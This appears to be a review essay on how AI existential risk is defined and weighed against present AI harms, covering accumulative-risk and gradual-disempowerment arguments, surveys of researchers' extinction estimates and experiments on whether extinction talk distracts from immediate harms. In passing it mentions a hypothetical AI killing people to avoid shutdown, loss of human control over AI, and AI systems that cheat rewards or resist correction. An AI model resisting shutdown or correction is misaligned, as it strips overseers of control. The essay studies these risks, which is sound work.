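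In her more direct argument about priority, she says that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real", and that treating hypothetical harms as more important draws money and legislators' attention away from existing ones. But a harm can be real and still be less dangerous than one that may come, which is why people insure houses that have never burned down. She can still reasonably ask for better evidence before a government puts a possible disaster ahead of a known one. She also challenges companies to stop releasing AI tools that they say could end humanity. That challenge does not depend on how existential risk is defined, and it is stronger the more seriously a company takes that risk.

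Buolamwini does not object to preventing fatal AI systems and supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. An essay in TIME argues that present harms and the risk of extinction share root causes, so people working on either have much room to cooperate. Rules that made companies answerable for their systems might help with both. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks society must choose one problem, but it doesn't settle how to divide funding when the two problems require different work.

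### Where the ranking comes from

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) accept the definition of existential risk that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković gave in 2008, but object to the priority given to such risks. The definition covers threats of extinction and of a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life of intelligent life from Earth. In their summary table, they place algorithmic bias, false information from chatbots and threats to privacy outside existential risk, but recommend taking these harms seriously. They object that warnings about extinction push such harms aside. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a short version of the paper, they write that the warnings make present problems appear "trifling".

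They do not always apply their definition strictly. They count extreme weather as an existential risk because it could endanger many lives, cause famine and "annihilate entire communities", but under their definition these harms would be an existential catastrophe only if they led to extinction or a permanent worldwide decline. Evidently, even people who accept the narrow definition are tempted to stretch it to cover the loss of a community.

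The claim that an existential risk deserves more attention than a harm happening now depends on a view about what matters that does not follow from the definition of existential risk. Jecker and colleagues quote two defences of such a view. Ord argues that putting the present first favours a tiny minority of humans over the "overwhelming majority yet to be born". William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, asks readers to imagine living through every human life, past and future, and consider what they would want people to do today.

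Suppose two donors can each either save 1,000 people from malaria for certain or reduce the probability of extinction by one in a hundred million. The first counts only people alive now. Using the earlier figures, the reduction in risk would save 80 of them on average, so she chooses malaria. The second also counts Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, so by her count the same reduction would save a hundred million lives on average, and she chooses to reduce the risk of extinction. They choose differently even though they agree on what an existential risk is and how probable it is.

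Jecker and colleagues offer several reasons to resist the second donor's reasoning. One is the familiar point that people are not wronged by never existing, though this does not apply to the people an AI would kill. Jecker and colleagues also point out that most of the best-known advocates of this reasoning come from a narrow group of Western philosophers and people in the technology industry, and that other traditions start from different premises. On one reading of the African ethic of ubuntu, people may show some partiality to those they are close to, including people alive now. Yet Jecker and colleagues also cite the philosopher Kevin Behrens, who says that African thought tends to see past, present and future generations as one community. This view gives people a reason to care about humanity's future without adding up possible lives.

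Separating the definition from the ranking answers the charge that the word itself ranks victims, but it does not entirely clear the people who chose the word. Bostrom designed his category to pick out the disasters he thought most important, and Greaves narrowed hers partly to help people concentrate on the dangers they worry about. A reader who sees "existential" at the top of a grid and "endurable" lower down will probably take the order as a ranking, even if she does not accept the ethical premise behind it.

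Jecker and colleagues also suspect a conflict of interest, because companies that profit from AI lead much of the public discussion of its ethics. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports that Jecker suggested technology leaders know fears of distant calamity can distract from present harms. These companies may still be right about the danger, but their stake in AI is a good reason to want independent estimates.

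Their paper contains little evidence that attention has shifted. It cites a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists in which 69% said AI tools could lead researchers to rely on patterns without understanding them, and 58% said results could entrench bias. The poll was about AI in science, so it cannot show how respondents ranked extinction against other dangers, but nothing in it suggests they had forgotten the nearer ones. The case about money is stronger. Jecker and colleagues report MacAskill's concession that his view supports moving resources away from present concerns, such as the plight of the global poor, and towards preventing existential risks. He and his critics agree that some people now alive would receive less help, but disagree about whether that is fair to them.

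## Existential risk that builds up from present harms, 2018–2025

Some researchers think an existential catastrophe could grow out of many ordinary harms, with no obvious moment at which it begins. People who argue over which to fund first treat present harms and existential risks as separate problems, but these researchers doubt that they are. If the researchers are right, some of the people whom AI and other technologies are hurting today might turn out to be early victims of such a catastrophe.

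### Boring apocalypses

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, accepted Bostrom's account of the outcome to avoid but thought that researchers had considered too few ways of reaching it. Most had looked for a single event, such as a nuclear war, that could finish humanity fairly quickly. Past civilizations often declined slowly and for several tangled reasons, and Liu and colleagues called an ending of this kind a "boring apocalypse". They borrowed a formula from the study of disasters:

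Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an external danger, a vulnerability is a weakness in people or their institutions, and exposure is the contact between the two. In an earthquake, the tremor is the hazard, buildings that cannot withstand it are the vulnerability, and their location in an earthquake zone is the exposure. Read as multiplication, the formula implies that there is no risk if any of the three is missing. An earthquake in an empty desert, for example, kills nobody because nobody is exposed to it.

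For a few hazards, the other two terms hardly matter. A physics experiment that made this region of space uninhabitable would kill everyone, however well they had prepared. But a society can also be so vulnerable that an ordinary hazard could destroy it. Liu and colleagues mention the world's dependence on a few staple crops, which a single disease might wipe out. Some vulnerabilities are deliberate. Nuclear powers that keep missiles ready to launch on warning accept a higher chance of accidental war because they think this policy deters their enemies.

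On this view, a type of hazard that has hurt people many times before, such as an economic crisis, might end civilization because the world has become more vulnerable to it. A vulnerability can also grow for decades without hurting anyone. For example, people who depend on a few staple crops may eat well until a disease strikes those crops.

### Harms that raise the risk of something worse

Liu and colleagues also suggested that unemployment, cyberattacks and propaganda from AI might weaken international cooperation, leaving humanity less able to deal with other dangers. Ord calls this kind of indirect threat an existential risk factor, meaning a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes humanity less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could kill millions of people without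 threatening the species and still push the countries fighting it to develop or use worse weapons. A risk factor can therefore already have harmed any number of people.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, propose that some effects of AI that researchers have already documented are risk factors of this kind, even if nobody ever builds an AI system with human-level general intelligence. They discuss arms races, cyberattacks, surveillance, the power of technology companies and the spread of false information. One of their chains of cause and effect runs from social media to pandemics:

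1. Social media companies use AI to choose which posts people see, and tune it to hold their attention and earn advertising revenue.
2. The AI favours emotionally charged posts, often angry ones, and shows people views like their own. They become more polarised, and false claims spread more easily.
3. People who are misinformed and divided lose trust in public institutions.
4. During a pandemic, fewer of them quarantine, wear masks or accept vaccines.
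5. A disease that people could have contained spreads further. If it is deadly enough, it might cause an existential catastrophe.

There is less evidence for the items towards the end of the list. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite many studies of social media, including research on how a Russian organisation used features of Facebook's feed in 2016 to gather like-minded users and prime them for disinformation. They also point to false claims about COVID-19. These show that misinformation circulated widely, but not how many people it persuaded, or how many of those people would otherwise have followed official advice. Nobody has observed the last step. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer a hypothesis, and they do not try to weigh these dangers against the ways AI might reduce existential risk.

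But even a small increase in risk could matter. Suppose that the chance of a pandemic killing everyone this century is one in 1,000, and that distrust raises it by a tenth (both figures are invented). The added risk is one in 10,000, which equals an average loss of 800,000 people alive today. Someone who refused a vaccine because of a false claim online, and then died of COVID-19, would have been harmed by the same spread of distrust that raised the risk for everyone else.

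Surveillance could lead to catastrophe more directly, because a permanent repressive regime would itself be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition. When police use facial recognition to find and imprison a dissident today, the dissident suffers the same kind of harm that such a regime would inflict permanently and on far more people.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further than Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen by arguing that the social harms of AI might together cause an existential catastrophe, as well as making other dangers worse. She takes her definition of existential risk from Ord, as the potential for outcomes that would cause human extinction or "an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive". Her proposal keeps this definition and concerns how such an outcome might come about.

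The decisive hypothesis, as she calls it, is that existential risk from AI lies in abrupt, large-scale events, usually caused by a superintelligence. Her main example is Bostrom's story of an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people so that they cannot switch it off, and may turn their bodies into paperclips. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

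Kasirzadeh quotes Ord in support of the decisive view because Ord says that a catastrophe is a single decisive event and not "any combination of events that is bad in sum". This does not clearly rule out a slow build-up. Ord also calls the catastrophe "the point where we failed" and dates a climate catastrophe to the moment when later extinction becomes unavoidable, which might pass unnoticed. An event can be decisive because it settles the future, even if it is not sudden. On this reading, one of Kasirzadeh's small disruptions could be the decisive event if it made recovery impossible. But the disruptions before it would then have led up to the catastrophe without being part of it.

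She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals hack internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators to steal people's identities, and private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. People who know they are under constant surveillance have stopped expressing dissent.

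Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to restore order. AI errors that had seemed minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to act together, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Many people in this scenario lose their jobs, savings or privacy well before the cyberattack.

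### How small harms could cross a threshold

Kasirzadeh explains the scenario with systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complicated whole affect one another. She concentrates on the economy, politics and the military. A disturbance in one part spreads to the others and grows as its effects combine. It may eventually push the whole system suddenly into a different state.

How far a disturbance grows depends on feedback. Negative feedback corrects a disturbance, as when high food prices lead farmers to plant more, while positive feedback makes it larger. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

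Some invented numbers show how this could produce a threshold. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100, and it can survive any shock smaller than its current resilience. Harms from AI remove five points a year and repairs restore three, so after thirty years its resilience is 40. A cyberattack of size 50, which the society would have survived at any time in the first 24 years, would now cause it to collapse, even though the damage in each year was small. The decline would be faster if the society also became worse at making repairs as it weakened.

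Kasirzadeh does not say where the real threshold lies. She thinks setting one would require risk assessments, historical comparisons, expert judgment and regular revision. She describes it as the point where negative feedback can no longer contain a worsening process. That description identifies when a collapse becomes unstoppable, but not whether it will be permanent, and her own definition also requires the collapse to be unrecoverable. A bank run, for example, can pass the point where anyone can stop it, and the economy may still recover within a few years.

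Her scenario does not quite show that the collapse would be existential, because it ends with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse a real possibility, not a certainty. She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ruining humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to think a collapse would spread, but most of those economies recovered. Interconnection does support her case in one respect, since a worldwide collapse might leave no intact society to help the survivors. But they could still rebuild without help, even if it took centuries.

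### Losing control without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow catastrophe that happens without a triggering event. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI could do the same work better or more cheaply, competition would push companies and governments to use it, because those that refused would fall behind.

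Institutions would then have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Solving the problem in one area may make it worse in another. For example, if the government paid an income to everyone who had lost a job to AI, those people would rely on the government even though it no longer needed them.

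Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy even though the economy is rich. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes one way this could happen, in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford what they need to survive. In relative disempowerment, people may stay as wealthy as they are today but lose their influence over what happens. Kulveit and colleagues consider even this an enormous loss of human potential. They compare it to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. The comparison is apt, but it leaves out the forced removals that Whyte describes.

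Unlike Kasirzadeh's scenario, which has many victims before the catastrophe, relative disempowerment might have few obvious victims even afterwards. Someone who loses her job to AI and lives comfortably on a government income may not feel that anything terrible has happened to her. It would also be hard to say when the catastrophe occurred. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they leave the location of any tipping point to further research.

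They do give a better reason than Kasirzadeh for thinking the damage would last. Governments that committed terrible crimes in the past always needed people to run them, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A government that relied on AI for its revenue, administration and police might not have this weakness.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and so show societies moving towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is somewhat unfair, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to allow for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make resistance difficult.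 But Jedlička is right that neither account gives much weight to political conflict. He points out that people respond to what they believe is happening, so a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Similarly, the expectation that AI will take control could provoke a reaction that changes the outcome.

If he is right, the same harm could have opposite effects. A wave of job losses might weaken a society but also lead voters to demand laws that protect it. At the time, nobody could be sure which effect would be stronger.

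### Victims of the catastrophe or of its causes

Suppose a hospital patient dies in 2030 because a cyberattack shuts down her life support. Ten years later, similar attacks and many other harms lead to the permanent collapse of civilization. She might have been an early victim of the existential catastrophe, or only a victim of something that helped cause it.

Under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until a later event makes it collapse. If the collapse is the catastrophe, the patient is like Archduke Franz Ferdinand, whose assassination in June 1914 helped to start the First World War but whom few people would list among its casualties. In gradual disempowerment, the catastrophe consists of people losing their influence, so the first people to lose it are more like the soldiers who died that August, who were plainly casualties although nobody yet knew how large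 the war would become.

One could also treat everything from the first serious disruptions to the final collapse as one long event. Historians who date the Second World War from Japan's invasion of China in 1937, rather than from 1939, similarly count the people killed in Nanjing that winter among its victims. The earlier date is plausible only because the fighting in Asia later merged with the war in Europe. If Japan had made peace with China in 1938, hardly anyone would call the dead of Nanjing victims of a world war, though their deaths would have been just as terrible.

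Whether the patient is a victim of an existential catastrophe can likewise depend on what happens after her death. If civilization collapses, people can reasonably say that she was one of the first to die in the catastrophe. If governments secure their hospitals in 2031 and society recovers, she was the victim of a cyberattack but not of an existential catastrophe, because none occurred. (Someone who defines a catastrophe ex ante would look at how far humanity's prospects had already fallen, not at whether society later recovered.) Whatever happens later, somebody harmed her, and her family can demand compensation without waiting for the outcome.

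Even if no collapse ever follows, the patient might still be a victim of an existential risk, depending on what "risk" means. If it means the possible collapse, she is not a victim, because the collapse never happened. If it means the probability of a collapse, she is a victim only if exposure to a risk is itself a harm, in which case everyone else is a victim too. But "risk" can also mean the cause of a possible disaster, the sense Kasirzadeh uses for illustration. A pedestrian who survives being hit by a drunk driver is a victim of a risk in this sense. Likewise, if cyberattacks could help cause an existential catastrophe, the patient was a victim of an existential risk, whatever happens after 2030.

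### Whether any serious harm would qualify

This use of the term could make it too broad to help anyone decide what to prevent first, because almost any serious harm weakens society a little and so might contribute to its collapse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include the carbon emissions from training AI models in their chart of risk factors. They cite an estimate that training one language model produced 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. If training that model was an existential risk factor, the flights were too, and the term would cover both air travel and engineered pandemics.

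Defenders of the accumulative view can reply that the outcome still has to be irreversible. Kasirzadeh requires a collapse without recovery, and Kulveit and colleagues require permanent disempowerment. Neither a financial crisis nor the fall of a civilization that people later rebuilt would qualify as an existential catastrophe. The irreversible loss also has to be to humanity as a whole, since every death is irreversible for the person who dies. Kasirzadeh adds that not every social risk from AI has existential implications, and says she chose the harms in her scenario for their potential to affect whole systems.

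This clearly limits which outcomes count as existential catastrophes, but not what could count as a cause. Even a trivial harm could contribute slightly to an irreversible collapse. A sensible solution is to judge each harm by how much it raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. Distrust would deserve attention as an existential risk factor if it added one in 10,000 to the chance of extinction, but flights that added one in a trillion would not.

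These contributions are hard to estimate if harms interact as Kasirzadeh describes. In the earlier example, losing five points of resilience makes little difference to a society that has 100, but leaves a society that has only 52 unable to survive a shock of size 50. How much a present harm matters therefore depends on what other damage society has suffered and how much of it people repair. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that such interactions are hard to model and suggests computer simulations as the next step.

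## What people in AI safety mean by the term, 2023–2026

Bostrom, Ord, Greaves and Kasirzadeh all allow for existential catastrophes that people survive. In everyday use, people who work on AI safety often mean only extinction, and some switch between the two meanings within a single page. The difference matters because extinction is the only existential catastrophe that living people can be certain has not happened.

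### From "existential" to "extinction"

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are linked websites where many people in AI safety discuss their work. *Existential risk*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, defines an existential risk by its "astronomically large negative consequences" for humanity, and gives extinction and a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime as examples. The entry then quotes Bostrom's 2002 definition, but its own is looser because it doesn't require the damage to be permanent. Greaves's example of a sadist who tortures an astronomical number of people before life returns to normal would satisfy it.

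Further down, Bloom and colleagues argue that nobody can estimate existential risk from the past, because the probability that an existential catastrophe has already happened, given that we exist, "is always 0". This is true of extinction but not of permanent totalitarianism, their other example, because people would exist under it and might not know it was permanent. The mistake looks like a slip, since they had just been writing about "an extinction risk", but it makes the historical claim that no existential catastrophe has happened true by definition.

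On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not contain the word "existential", but an announcement on a forum for people in the field, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, expressed the hope that it would make "AI x-risk" (existential risk from AI) more acceptable to discuss in public.

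Nobody needs "extinction" explained, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord had recommended the term "extinction risk" to people who mean extinction. But by using that word, the statement leaves out a permanent dictatorship that keeps power through AI.

The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on AI extinction risk compared AI with pandemics only three years after COVID-19 began killing millions of people, so they cannot have thought that a risk must be free of victims. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the extinction risk comes from "advanced, future AI systems", but it is also crucial to address the harm that AI is already doing. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment among the "immediate AI risks". A preamble to the statement, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*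 (2023), explains that people were already discussing many "important and urgent risks from AI" but found it difficult to voice concerns about some of the most severe.

By September 2026 some researchers no longer thought of human extinction from AI as a distant danger. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

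Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such a loss of control could be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, but Christiano's statement is not quite the extinction warning described in the headline, because people might live for centuries after losing control of AI.

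The slang term "p(doom)", for a person's estimate of the probability of disaster from AI, has the same ambiguity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces a list of such estimates as probabilities of human extinction, but cites a definition that refers to "existentially catastrophic outcomes". The list gives Hinton's estimate as 50%. Under the cited definition, readers cannot tell how much of that 50% is the chance that everyone dies.

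### What a 10% chance covers

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, an organisation that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its 2023 survey asked for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each participant saw one of three versions of the question, which asked about future advances in AI in general, only about humans' inability to control advanced AI, or about the next 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", although all three versions also cover disempowerment.

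The median answer to the general version was 5% in 2023. In the next survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, warns that these figures are not estimates of extinction alone. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and those at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

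A researcher who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone and an 8% chance of permanently disempowering people without killing them would put the combined risk at 10%. A colleague who thinks extinction is the only danger, and gives it a 10% chance, would report the same figure. But the first researcher thinks a catastrophe would probably leave billions of survivors.

People in AI safety draw this distinction when they can comment on their answers. In February 2026, organisers of a meeting for leaders in the field asked attendees how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The median among the 59 who agreed to share their answers was 25%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. That person would presumably not count every case of disempowerment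 as an existential catastrophe, whereas Kulveit and colleagues regard even a comfortable loss of influence as an enormous loss of potential.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of people who attended an event at Harvard, uses similar wording. Its title refers to existential risk, but its main question was about extinction or severe disempowerment. The audience's mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, far above that of AI researchers, probably in part because people who were already worried chose to attend.

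Some forecasters use a threshold based on deaths instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026. The institute asked about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Such a disaster would kill about 800 million people, but humanity could recover. The question would not cover a bloodless, permanent dictatorship.

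Researchers give a very different impression when asked what worries them most rather than what they think is likely. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 to name in their own words the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3.4% of the answers fell under "existential risk", compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. O’Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the field's focus on speculative long-term dangers.

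The figure depends partly on how they sorted the answers. They defined the category as a fear of "catastrophic or irreversible harm", but counted disempowerment (1.0%) and problems of alignment and control (4.0%) separately. Together, the three would come to at most 8.4%, since one answer could belong to several categories. The results also do not contradict those of AI Impacts. A researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of causing a permanent catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, because she sees it every day or thinks she can do something about it.

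### Whether AI safety means preventing every kind of harm

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety "just in case it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from developing or using AI systems. Research aimed at preventing wrongful arrests or deepfake pornography caused by AI therefore belongs to the field as much as research aimed at preventing extinction does. This definition covers the field of research and does not change the definition of existential risk.

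Many people in the field would probably agree with the Safety Conception if asked. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think these people often speak and act as if they held a narrower view, the Catastrophic Conception, under which AI safety is mainly or only about catastrophic harm from future systems. They borrow the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members think they are using, and its operative concept, which determines how they apply the word in practice. For example, a club might describe itself as open to everyone but admit only people its members already know.

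Their evidence consists mainly of definitions and mission statements. In one paper, several prominent AI researchers describe "the AI safety problem" as the possibility that advanced AI will threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it. The founders of the Alignment Forum said they created it mainly because powerful AI might pose the greatest risk civilization has ever faced. In a 2022 guide to the field, Sam Bowman used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" (for artificial general intelligence) interchangeably, though he acknowledged that the first term could mean other things. Wikipedia's article defines AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harm, then adds that the field is "particularly concerned with existential risks".

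These examples are reasonable evidence that the narrow view is common, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini did not measure how common it is. Some of the quotations fit both views, because a field can be particularly concerned with one kind of harm without denying that other kinds are within its scope.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini next ask which concept people should use. They want one that explains why the field's central projects belong together and helps reduce harm from AI.

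Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing systems. Research on making a model resist manipulation, or on interpreting what happens inside it, can be applied to ordinary harms as well as to catastrophes. Language models produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because companies train them on text that contains both. The narrow definition would include work on one of these problems in the field and exclude work on the other, which would hide their common cause.

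Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare two imaginary research communities. One chooses projects and consults experts according to how much they are expected to reduce any kind of harm from AI. The other considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. The first community should prevent more harm because it never rejects a good project for addressing the wrong kind of harm. In the second, two researchers might run the same experiment on a present-day model, and only the one who described it as preparation for future systems would get credit for working on safety. Companies could also talk about remote catastrophes while resisting effective rules for the products they sell now.

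Someone worried about extinction might object that the first community would neglect it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm. They suspect it would not come first.

The comparison is a little too easy, because they stipulate that the first community ranks projects by how much harm each would prevent. Real researchers would have to estimate this, and specialists who have studied one danger for years may estimate it better. People would also have to agree on what counts as harm. A donor who counts only people alive now and one who counts 10<sup>16</sup> future lives could both accept the Safety Conception and still disagree about almost every grant.

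Their practical proposals don't depend on settling this. They recommend that AI companies stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that researchers who study either kind of harm publish in the same venues. Someone studying how AI systems deceive people, for example, could learn from existing research on misinformation.

### What researchers have published

Much of the published research on AI safety concerns fairly ordinary failures. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed this literature. They searched two large databases of academic papers, Web of Science and Scopus, for work on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They completed the search on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers, then found another 117 by following up the literature around 11 influential papers. They were left with 383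 after excluding papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a clear motive, or applied only to a very narrow use.

They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted data that cause a system to make mistakes. The next largest concerned a lack of monitoring, including privacy violations and systems whose workings nobody can inspect. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contained the papers that discuss existential risk directly, along with work on AI systems that cheat to get rewards or resist correction.

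Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe, and that defining the field by existential risk is misleading. They also worry that this definition drives away researchers who don't believe the predictions of extinction. They do not think existential risk is unimportant.

The search terms partly explain the result. "Robust" is a standard word in machine learning for a system that copes with imperfect data, so searching for it was likely to find many papers on noise, even though the reviewers later removed those with no stated interest in safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they also left out most research that had not been peer reviewed, as well as discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people write a lot about existential risk. Their review is good evidence that a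 large body of safety research has little to do with extinction, but it cannot show what people on those forums mean by "AI safety".

### Whether the focus on the future comes from the concept

The Catastrophic Conception requires the harm to be catastrophic and to come from future systems. Only the first condition has any basis in the definitions of existential risk. Bostrom, Ord and Greaves do not require the technology that causes a catastrophe to be new, so a system already in use could pose an existential risk.

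In 2023, people in AI safety concentrated on future systems because they thought existing ones were too weak to end humanity. That judgment about technology can change without the definition changing. By September 2026, Christiano was worried about the very near term.

Putting extinction ahead of other harms is also a judgment about priorities, and the name of a field can make that judgment harder to notice. Once "AI safety" means preventing extinction, officials who want advice on it may not think to invite someone who studies biased medical software, although nobody has argued that this subject matters less.

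### Whether talk of extinction diverts attention

Critics such as Buolamwini object that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI is hurting now. This is a causal claim, and its truth does not depend on how existential risk is defined. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which then distracts people from present harms. The first step may be wrong about the cause, since the release of ChatGPT could have led to both the investment and the talk of extinction. Increased investment also would not necessarily mean that people paid less attention to present harms.

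Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect individual people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Each group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

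Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely each harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be. If headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate those harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the difference between the two groups. Because the researchers tested many hypotheses, the last column gives p-values adjusted for chance findings; values below 0.05 conventionally count as statistically significant.

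| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability for immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability for immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
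| Capability for immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results for immediate harm suggests that reading about existential risk distracts people from it. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this effect, and its participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In the first experiment, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of both kinds of harm.

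Hoes and Gilardi say in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more accurate than their title. They use "existential" and "catastrophic" interchangeably, so their results concern alarming stories about AI in general more than any precise idea of existential risk. Participants could also give both kinds of harm the highest score, whereas a committee with time for one hearing has to choose. Reading five headlines in a survey is also not much like reading such stories for several years.

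An analysis posted on an online forum in late 2023 looked outside the laboratory for signs that existential risk was distracting people from present harms. Its author, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics, compared the months before and after interest in existential risk surged that spring. Google searches for critics such as Buolamwini, and for organisations that work on present harms, mostly held steady or increased. Several critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

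The author also estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for other topics, controlling for general interest in AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in searches for existential risk was associated with a 0.3-standard-deviation fall in searches for copyright and a rise of the same size in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The author acknowledged that the model was unrealistic because it left out other factors that could have influenced both kinds of search.

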